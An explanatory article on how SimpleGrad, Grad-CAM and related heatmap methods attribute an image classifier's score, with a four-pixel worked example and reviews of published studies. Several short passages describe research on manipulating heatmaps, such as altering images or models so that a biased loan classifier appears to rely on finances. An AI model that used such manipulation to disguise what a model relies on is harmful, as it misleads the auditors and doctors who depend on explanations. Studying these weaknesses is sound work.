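# Grad-CAM, LRP and SimpleGrad: what each heatmap measures and how it can be altered

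## Heatmaps for image classifiers: terms and a small example

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "rooster" or "fire truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular picture got its label. A heatmap is one attempt at an explanation. It scores each pixel or region of the picture by its importance to one class, and software usually draws the scores as colours over the picture. Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and SimpleGrad are three common methods for computing a heatmap. They compute different quantities, so they can mark different parts of the same picture.

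People want explanations because a model can predict well for a bad reason. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, retell a case from medicine. A model for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia learned that asthmatic patients with heart problems had a much lower risk than healthy people. The pattern was in the data because most of those patients were under strict medical supervision, but a hospital that acted on it would have given less care to the people who needed it most. A doctor who saw what the model relied on would have caught the mistake. That model did not use images, but an X-ray classifier can go wrong in the same way, and a heatmap is the usual tool for checking.

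### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of brightness values, and a colour picture as three such grids, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network processes these grids in layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three by three. The network places a filter over a patch of the grid, multiplies the values underneath by the weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and records the sum. It repeats this at every position. Most networks then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting grid is the filter's feature map. For instance, a filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right produces a feature map with high values wherever a bright area borders a dark one on its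 right.

The feature maps of one layer are the input to the next, so later filters can respond to textures and parts of objects. The grids also shrink because the network merges neighbouring positions. In a typical VGG network, a standard design discussed below, the last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 positions from a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each position corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels but also depends on a wider area around it.

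The final layers turn these feature maps into one number per class, the score, for which "logit" is another name. The softmax function then converts the scores $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

If a classifier has two classes with scores 6 and 4, the softmax function converts these scores to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Scores of 106 and 104 give the same probabilities, since only the difference counts. The probability of "rooster" can therefore rise merely because the score of "hen" fell, and a heatmap of the probability would mix evidence for one class with evidence against another. Heatmap methods mostly avoid this by explaining the score. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, explain the value before the softmax. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations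 with Off-Manifold Detergent*, describe this as the general convention.

All three methods work backwards from the score, and two of them use its gradient. The gradient with respect to the pixels is a list of partial derivatives, one per pixel value. Each derivative, $\partial S/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes as pixel $i$ gets brighter while the other pixels stay the same. If it equals 4, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.04. Backpropagation computes the whole list in a single backward pass, even for a colour picture with some 150,000 values. It starts at the score and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the input. Developers use the same procedure in training to find out how to adjust the weights. For a heatmap, the weights stay fixed, and the derivatives are with respect to pixels or feature maps.

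### Three meanings of "important"

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes an attribution method as one that returns a number for every input feature, distributing credit or blame for the prediction among them. For an image, the features are pixels, and the numbers arranged in the shape of the image form an attribution heatmap. This description doesn't specify what "credit" means, and people who look at a heatmap may want to know at least three different things.

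A pixel's sensitivity is how much the score would move if that pixel changed slightly. SimpleGrad, which shows the gradient as a picture, measures sensitivity. A completely black pixel can have high sensitivity, because the derivative describes what would happen if the pixel changed.

They may instead want to know how much each pixel contributed to the score that the classifier actually gave, which LRP aims to measure. LRP divides the score among the neurons of each layer in turn, down to the pixels. In its exact form, the shares in every layer add up to the score, a property called conservation. If the score is a plain weighted sum, nobody disputes that each pixel contributed its value times its weight. For other scores, there is no neutral answer. Suppose the score is the product of two pixels, 2 × 3 = 6. Setting either pixel to zero makes the score zero, so there is a case for crediting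 each with all 6, but then the shares add up to 12. Any method that divides the 6 between them needs a rule for doing so. The central claim of Sarpong and Commey's survey is that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a map is meaningful only together with those assumptions.

A radiologist may care about neither of these and only want to know whether the evidence was in the lung or at the margin of the film. Grad-CAM gives this kind of regional map. It combines the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, normally the last, and software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, note that its resolution is much coarser than that of LRP. Sarpong and Commey add that maps of this family do not completely decompose the score at the pixel level, so the values in a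 Grad-CAM map do not generally sum to the score.

Samek and colleagues use an example to separate sensitivity from contribution. A classifier correctly labels a photograph "rooster", although yellow flowers cover part of the bird. They argue that a sensitivity map would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels to reveal more of the rooster would raise the score. A map of contributions would instead mark the red comb and wattle, because the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. However, a gradient describes very small changes, and replacing flowers with feathers is a large one, so the gradient may not be high there. The distinction still holds, but it does not make sensitivity the worse thing to measure. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tries such methods on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations, finds a use for both. It recommends LRP more for auditing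 which variables a network relies on than for diagnosing where the system itself is unstable.

### How alike are two heatmaps?

Much of the evidence on heatmaps comes from comparing maps before and after a change to the picture, or maps from two different models. Comparing them by eye is a poor method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps being tested. Researchers therefore use numerical measures, four of which are common.

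Spearman's rank correlation replaces the values in each heatmap with their ranks and then correlates the ranks. The four-pixel heatmaps (4, 3, 2, 1) and (10, 3, 2, 1) put the pixels in the same order, so their Spearman correlation is 1, the maximum. The Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and is about 0.89 here, because the first pixel of the second map is so much larger than the others. Both measures run from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that one map is of little help in guessing the other.

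LRP maps and raw gradients contain negative numbers, but many pictures of heatmaps show only absolute values. This choice can change the rank correlation between two maps. For example, the rank correlation between (4, 3, 2, 1) and (−4, −3, −2, −1) is −1 with the signs and 1 without them. Adebayo and colleagues report both versions for this reason. When a paper gives only one rank correlation, the reader needs to know which version it is.

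The top-k overlap, a cruder measure, is the number of pixels that rank among the k most important in both maps. Ghorbani and colleagues use k = 1,000 because, they argue, only the most important features matter in many settings. In a 224 by 224 image, 1,000 pixels are about 2 percent of the total, so two unrelated maps would share about 2 percent of their top pixels by chance.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from the study of image quality. It slides a small window over both maps and computes, at each position,

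$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean within the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two maps, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The terms with the means compare average brightness, and the others compare contrast and pattern. The final figure is the average over all windows, and identical maps get 1. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, use SSIM and the Pearson correlation together with the mean squared error, for which a value near zero means that the maps are alike. They give the range of both SSIM and the Pearson correlation as 0 to 1, but either can be negative when one map is high where the other is low.

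Each measure has a weakness. Rank correlation counts every pixel equally, so the order of thousands of nearly irrelevant pixels can outweigh the order of the few that matter. Top-k overlap may fall to zero when a thin outline moves three pixels to the side, though a person would call the two maps the same. Papers also rescale maps before comparing them, for example so that the values add up to one, which removes any difference in overall magnitude. Adebayo and colleagues, who rescale their maps to lie between −1 and 1, concede that this hides properties such as the values adding up to the model's output.

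These measures compare one heatmap with another, so they also don't measure faithfulness, the degree to which a heatmap marks what the model's output depends on. A low value between two methods need not mean that either is wrong, since some disagreement is expected when methods measure different things. Low values are common. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

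### Test pictures, networks and tampering

Experiments in this field use a few common data sets and network designs. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its usual version has about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into ten classes. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected layers, and the number in VGG-16 or VGG-19 is the number of layers with weights. ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes it possible to train much deeper networks. DenseNet feeds every layer in a block the feature maps of all the earlier layers in that block.

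Someone can alter a heatmap by changing either the picture or the model. The change to the picture can be too small to see. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses the heatmap of a tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy. If the image has been altered, the doctor might cut in the wrong spot, even though the classifier still labels the image "malignant". Changing the model leaves the pictures as they are. In a scenario described by Anders and colleagues, a bank could do this to make a classifier that judges loan applicants by gender look as if it relied on their finances.

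### The four-pixel example

Real heatmaps have too many numbers to check by hand, so this example compares the methods on a very small classifier. Its pictures have four pixels, and the example explains the picture x = (2, 1, 1, 0). The classifier has one filter, with a single weight of 1 and no bias, so the filter copies the pixels into one feature map. The ReLU changes nothing because no pixel is negative, so the feature map is also (2, 1, 1, 0). The class score is a weighted sum of the feature map's four values.

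| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the picture | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight in the score | 1 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The score is (1 × 2) + (4 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (−1 × 0) = 6.

Because the score is a weighted sum, this example leaves out the difficulties that arise when pixels interact, but it is enough to distinguish the three meanings of "important". Pixel 1 is the brightest but has a weight of only 1. Pixel 2 is half as bright and has a weight of 4. Pixel 3 is as bright as pixel 2 but has a weight of 0, so it doesn't affect the score. Pixel 4 is black and adds nothing to the score, but its weight is negative, so brightening it would lower the score.

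## SimpleGrad: how sensitive the score is to each pixel

A SimpleGrad map gives each pixel $i$ the partial derivative of the class score $S_c$ with respect to that pixel:

$$M_i(x)=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Papers also call this map a saliency map, a sensitivity map or the vanilla gradient.

In the four-pixel example, the score is a weighted sum, so its derivative with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight, and the map is (1, 4, 0, −1). The map measures sensitivity, so pixel 4 gets a value of −1 even though it contributed nothing to the score of 6. Pixel 1 contributed 2 points and gets a value of the same magnitude.

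Software that computes this gradient may give a different result for pixel 4. The ReLU's slope changes from 0 to 1 at exactly zero. The example uses the slope for brightening, since a black pixel can't get darker. Backpropagation usually uses a slope of 0 at that point, so it would return 0 for pixel 4. If the pixel had a value of 0.001, backpropagation would return −1.

### Origin

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the gradient of the class probability to explain the decisions of classifiers in general. One test used a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Epoxides, a type of molecular fragment, generally make a compound more likely to cause them, and the gradients for this feature were mostly positive. For almost all steroids that contain an epoxide, however, the gradients were just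 below zero. Chemists already knew that steroids are an exception, so the gradients reflected a local fact that a single ranking of features for the whole data set would not have shown.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a deep network trained on ImageNet. They started from a linear score, where the size of a weight indicates how important its pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular picture $x_0$ its score is approximately

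$$S_c(x)\approx w^Tx+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The gradient thus gives the weights of a linear classifier that approximates the network near that one picture. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object. To test this, they turned the maps into object outlines and entered a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, but the winner had trained on object locations, while their network was trained only on labels. The maps evidently contain some information about where the object is.

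### From the gradient to a picture

A colour picture has three derivatives per pixel, but a heatmap shows only one value. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three. If the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.5, −0.6 and 0.1, their rule gives 0.6, whereas adding the three gives 0. The sum measures the effect of brightening all three channels equally, so a heatmap of sums would miss a pixel whose hue affects the score but whose brightness doesn't.

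Papers also differ on whether to keep the gradient's sign. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines the map as the gradient itself, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) defines it as the gradient's absolute value. In the four-pixel example, absolute values give (1, 4, 0, 1), and a viewer can no longer tell that pixel 4 would count against the class. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues found in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that the better choice depends on the data. Handwritten digits in the MNIST data set are always white on black, so a positive gradient is evidence for the digit. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, and the researchers got clearer maps from absolute values. They also capped the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map may otherwise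 look black.

Explaining the softmax probability instead of the score changes the map as well. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial x_i}=p_1p_2\left(\frac{\partial S_1}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\partial S_2}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

so the map includes the other class's gradient, and its values shrink towards zero as the classifier becomes certain. The literature has not settled which to use. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, with exceptions for methods prone to vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods locate the relevant region better with scores.

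*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) raises a more basic objection to using class scores. Adding the same function of the picture to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, since the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In the four-pixel example, adding five times pixel 3 to every score changes the map from (1, 4, 0, −1) to (1, 4, 5, −1). The predictions stay the same, but pixel 3, which had no effect on the original score, now has the highest value in the map.

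### Saturation

A pixel can decide the outcome and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a score that depends on a single input:

$$S(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The score rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays there. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so SimpleGrad gives the input no importance, although the score would be 0 without it. This problem, called saturation, could happen in a real classifier when a picture contains more than enough evidence for a class, such as so much fur that a little more or less doesn't change the score.

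Baehrens and colleagues had the same problem with a data point in the middle of its class, where the probability peaked and the gradient was zero. For such points they suggested second derivatives, which give a direction but no sign, and they acknowledged that these also fail if the function is completely flat. A low value in a SimpleGrad map is therefore weak evidence that a pixel was irrelevant.

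### Why the maps look noisy

SimpleGrad maps of photographs usually look like scattered dots that gather loosely around the object, partly because of the ReLU. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant while the same neurons are on and jumps when one switches on or off. A deep network has a huge number of neurons that can switch this way. For example, suppose the score is $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. For the pixels (0.51, 0.50), the score is 0.03 and the gradient is (3, −3). For (0.50, 0.51), the score is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0). The two images and their scores are almost the same, but the first map is nonzero at both pixels and the second is zero everywhere.

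Smilkov and colleagues observed such jumps in a trained network. They gradually changed a photograph into a slightly noisy copy that a person couldn't tell from the original, and plotted the derivatives for one pixel at each step. The network classified every picture correctly, yet the derivatives swung sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in each map. They concluded that the gradient at a single point is less meaningful than an average over nearby pictures. This is the basis of SmoothGrad, which is discussed with the other defences.

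Depth makes the jumps worse, at least before training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks with random weights and a single number as input. The gradients at neighbouring inputs were similar with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradient looked like white noise. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$ in a plain network with $L$ layers, which is about 0.001 for ten layers. In a suitably scaled ResNet it falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. They expect training to reduce the effect, so these rates don't carry over to a trained classifier.

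The dots may still be meaningful. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that a network may really depend on pixels scattered across the picture, in which case a noisy map would describe the network correctly.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Two other methods start from the same derivatives and are easy to confuse with SimpleGrad. Gradient times input, which *Sparks of Explainability* credits to Shrikumar and colleagues, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value:

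$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the four-pixel picture this gives each pixel's contribution, (2, 4, 0, 0), which adds up to the score of 6.

Smilkov and colleagues point out that when the gradient is multiplied by the input and black is 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier relies on it. Edges in the photograph can also appear in the heatmap where the gradient has none. The result also depends on how the software encodes brightness. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) showed this with two networks that make the same predictions from differently encoded digits. In the small example, if we subtract 2 from every pixel and give the filter a bias of 2 to compensate, the score is still 6 and SimpleGrad is still (1, 4, 0, −1), but gradient times input becomes (0, −4, 0, 2).

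Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, compares the picture with a baseline $x'$, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies by the difference:

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The Integrated Gradients values add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. The line from the baseline to the picture passes through the region where the score was still rising, so saturation no longer hides an input's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per picture, while SimpleGrad needs one.

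The table applies all three to the four-pixel picture, the saturated score at $x=2$, and the product of two pixels (2 × 3 = 6), where there was no neutral way to divide the credit.

| Method | Four-pixel picture | Saturated score | Product 2 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGrad | (1, 4, 0, −1) | 0 | (3, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 4, 0, 0) | 0 | (6, 6) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (2, 4, 0, 0) | 1 | (3, 3) |

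Gradient times input doesn't fix saturation, because an input of 2 with a gradient of 0 still scores 0. When the output is the product of two inputs and equals 6, the method gives each input a score of 6, so the scores add up to 12. Integrated gradients gives each input 3, which adds up to 6, but this split depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels score 0, as they do with gradient times input.

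### Do large gradients mark the pixels that matter?

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested Simonyan and colleagues' expectation that pixels with large derivatives are the important ones. They trained a classifier and ranked the pixels of every picture by the size of their gradient. They then made two altered data sets, one keeping only the top-ranked share of pixels in each picture and the other only the bottom-ranked share, with all other pixels set to zero. They trained a new network on each data set and subtracted the accuracy of the network trained on bottom-ranked pixels from that of the network trained on top-ranked pixels. The difference should be positive if large gradients mark useful pixels, whereas a random ranking gives zero on average.

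For small fully connected networks, the difference was positive on photographs of house numbers and close to zero on pictures of clothing. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever the data sets kept less than about 40 percent of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. Other designs did little better on CIFAR-10. With 20 percent of the pixels kept, the difference was about −5 percentage points for a DenseNet, 2 for an Inception network and 1 for a VGG. After adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to mislead it, the difference was about 15 points for all three.

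Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a new network trained on masked pictures may learn different features from the original, which weakens the test. The results also concern only the size of the gradient, and the paper's appendix contains conflicting accounts of rankings that use its sign.

They therefore built a data set, BlockMNIST, in which the relevant pixels are known. Each picture has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information about the class. The networks classified 99.99 percent of test pictures correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every picture and retrained the networks, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

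They attribute this to "feature leakage", meaning that the map for one picture also marks places where the evidence appears in other pictures. They proved that this can happen in a simplified setting with an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, where the gradient is equally large in every block that could have contained the signal and zero in the blocks that never contain it. LRP and integrated gradients also highlighted the uninformative block in BlockMNIST, so switching methods does not necessarily help.

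This is the same situation as the black fourth pixel, on a larger scale. Drawing part of a digit over the pattern could well change the score, so a high gradient there can be a correct measure of sensitivity. Shah and colleagues accept that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight. They object to how people use the map, because a viewer who sees the pattern light up will conclude that the classifier relied on it.

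### Newer networks

Plain gradient maps still look noisy in recent papers. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows a noisy map for a normally trained ResNet-50, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes the maps of normally trained models as noisy and diffuse.

Vision transformers cut the picture into square patches and combine them with weights that depend on the picture. *DAVE* (2026) points out that their gradient therefore reflects both the weights applied to the input and how those weights change with the input. For example, if the weight on a pixel of value $x$ is also $x$, the output is $x^2$ and the derivative is $2x$, half from the weight and half from the change in the weight. The method proposed in *DAVE* discards the part due to the change. That makes sense for someone who wants to know what the network did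 with this picture, but the full derivative is still the right measure of how sensitive the score is to each pixel.

The patches can also show up in the heatmap. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found a block pattern in its maps of a transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. These maps show how training images influence a prediction, but they also come from gradients with respect to pixels, so a SimpleGrad map of the same network may well have the pattern. The block edges come from how the network divides the image and don't indicate the object's outline.

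## Grad-CAM: which regions of the last feature maps support a class

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a smooth heatmap of regions instead of the scattered dots of SimpleGrad. Like SimpleGrad, it uses the gradient of the class score, but it stops backpropagation at a late convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) to show which image regions a convolutional network uses as evidence for a class, without changing or retraining the network.

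### The calculation

The user chooses a picture, a class $c$ and a convolutional layer, normally the last one. The software then takes five steps.

1. It runs the network on the picture and keeps the layer's feature maps $A^1,\dots,A^K$, as they are after the ReLU.
2. It backpropagates from the class score $S_c$ to these feature maps, which gives a derivative for every position in every map.
3. It averages the derivatives within each map. With $Z$ positions per map, the weight of map $k$ is

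$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

5. It enlarges this small grid to the size of the picture, usually by blending neighbouring values, and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.

In VGG-16, the second step produces about 100,000 derivatives, and the third reduces them to 512 weights, one per feature map. The last step rescales every heatmap that isn't blank so that its brightest spot has a value of 1. A class with hardly any support can therefore get as vivid a heatmap as the predicted class.

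### The four-pixel example

The example has a single feature map, (2, 1, 1, 0), and the derivatives of the score with respect to it are (1, 4, 0, −1). Their average is 1, so the Grad-CAM map is (2, 1, 1, 0), the same as the picture. It ranks pixel 1 first, although pixel 1 contributed 2 points to the score and pixel 2 contributed 4. Pixels 2 and 3 get the same value, although pixel 3 has a weight of zero.

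Even the black pixel affects the heatmap. Changing its weight from −1 to −9 would leave the score at 6, because the pixel's value is 0, but the average derivative would become −1. Every value in the map would then be zero or negative, so the heatmap would be blank.

A Grad-CAM value is high where the picture activates feature maps that have, on average, a positive effect on the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues instead describe the highlighted pixels as those whose intensity should increase to raise the score, but that describes sensitivity and is wrong for pixel 3.

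With one feature map, Grad-CAM can only return a scaled copy of that map or a blank heatmap. A real network has hundreds of maps that respond to different patterns, and the weights set how much each map contributes to the heatmap. If the map for a rooster's comb gets a large weight and the map for grass a small one, the heatmap marks the comb. Grad-CAM works well if a pattern counts equally toward the class wherever it appears in the picture. The weights can also be misleading when a feature map is the same for every picture. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) exploit this in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* to produce heatmaps of their choice.

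### Class activation mapping

In some networks a pattern does count equally everywhere. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used such networks for class activation mapping (CAM), the method that Grad-CAM generalises. After the last convolutional layer, the network replaces each feature map with its average, a step called global average pooling. A single fully connected layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Leaving out the bias, the score is

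$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the CAM value at position $(i,j)$. The score is the average of these values, so CAM divides the score exactly among the positions of the last feature maps.

The disadvantage is that many networks don't have this structure. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from several well-known designs, added global average pooling and retrained the networks. On ImageNet, the share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent for VGG. For AlexNet, an older design, it rose from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9. Grad-CAM avoids this loss of accuracy because it obtains its weights from the gradient of the existing network.

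If the network has the CAM structure, Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as CAM, except that it removes the negative values. The derivative of the score is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position of map $k$, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Weighting the maps by these derivatives gives the CAM map divided by $Z$, and rescaling cancels the division. ResNets and DenseNets have this structure, but VGG doesn't. The four-pixel classifier would have it if all four pixels had the same weight. With a weight of 1.5 each, the score would again be 6, the contributions would be (3, 1.5, 1.5, 0), and Grad-CAM would reproduce their proportions exactly.

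### What averaging discards

VGG gives every position of its last feature maps a separate weight in the next layer, as the four-pixel classifier does. A filter that responds to fur may then affect the class score strongly in the middle of the picture and not at all at the edge. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by one number, which discards where the gradient was large. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) argues that Grad-CAM can therefore highlight places the model didn't use.

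Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own derivative:

$$H^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. This is gradient times input with feature maps in place of pixels, so the four-pixel picture again gets (2, 4, 0, 0).

If a network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks only places that raised the score. The score of such a network is a bias plus a weighted sum of the activations, so its derivative with respect to each activation is that activation's weight. Before the ReLU, each HiResCAM value is therefore the sum of the weighted activations at one position. Grad-CAM has the same guarantee only if the network also has global average pooling, which makes the two maps identical.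 The proof covers neither method for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG.

Draelos and Carin also compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. They measured how far each map was from the locations the model had used. Their proof identifies those locations with the HiResCAM map, so HiResCAM's distance was necessarily 0. Grad-CAM's average distance was between 0.63 and 3.03, depending on the class and network. This shows the methods differ in trained networks, but it isn't independent evidence for HiResCAM.

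The difference could matter in medicine. Draelos and Carin show heatmaps for two lung abnormalities that a model predicted from chest CT scans. For the same model and scan, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM map might have rejected the model for relying on the wrong organ. Because the two examples were hand-picked, they don't indicate how often the methods disagree in this way.

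In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) ran a test in which they knew, without relying on a heatmap method, that part of the picture couldn't affect the scores. They trained a network similar to VGG-16 but kept the weights on the bottom nine of the 14 rows in its last feature maps at zero. As a result, the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows couldn't affect any score. The network still classified 66.5 percent of ImageNet validation pictures correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the same design without the restriction.

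Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made 200 pictures, each with two animals of the same kind, one of them mostly in the strip that the network couldn't see. Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the strip. To measure how much, they took the square root of the sum of squared heatmap values in the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole heatmap. The result was about 22 percent, compared with 49 percent for a uniform heatmap. HiResCAM scored 0 because the derivatives at the bottom of the feature maps are zero.

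HiResCAM made the opposite mistake. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61 percent of the picture, although only the bottom 24 percent could not affect the network's output. The upper positions of the feature maps also depend on pixels further down, and enlarging the grid does not account for this. Even where Draelos and Carin's guarantee holds, it applies to positions in the feature maps, so pixels outside the highlighted area may also have mattered.

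Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's maps with occlusion maps, which record how the score changes when a patch of the picture is covered. Over 2,510 pictures, the average rank correlation was 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM. So Grad-CAM's maps carry some information about what the network uses, but the correlation is too low to be sure that the network uses any particular region they highlight.

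*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found negligible differences between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on malware files converted into images. This is mathematically expected for a network with global average pooling, so the finding is weak evidence about other network designs.

Grad-CAM may also be better for outlining objects. Draelos and Carin showed 42 online workers pairs of heatmaps, and for most classes the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlights to be larger and more focused on the object. But if the model recognised a train by its tracks, a faithful heatmap should mark the tracks, even though they aren't part of the train.

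### Negative evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they probably belong to other classes in the picture. Keeping them raised the error rate for locating objects from 59.65 to 74.98 percent. But removing them makes a region that counts against the class look the same as one that has no effect.

Some evidence disappears even earlier, when Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps. If one map contributes 3 at some position and another contributes −3, the total is 0 and the heatmap shows nothing there, although there was strong evidence both for and against the class.

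Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient and repeat the calculation to look for evidence against a class. They call the result a counterfactual explanation. It is meant to mark regions whose removal would make the model more confident in the class, such as the region showing a dog when the class is "cat".

### Resolution and the choice of layer

For VGG-16, a Grad-CAM heatmap contains only 196 values, in a 14 by 14 grid. Many newer networks have a last grid of 7 by 7, or 49 values. The smooth outlines in published pictures come from enlarging the heatmap, which adds no information about the network. Thin objects can disappear from the map. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps missed bicycles, and they suspect the coarse grid is the cause.

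A coarse map is enough for some questions. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from a search engine, in which 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair, which suggested that the classifier relied on gender. Its errors supported this, since it mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. So did retraining with added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, which raised accuracy on a more balanced test set from 82 to 90 percent. The new model's heatmaps marked white coats and stethoscopes in some pictures.

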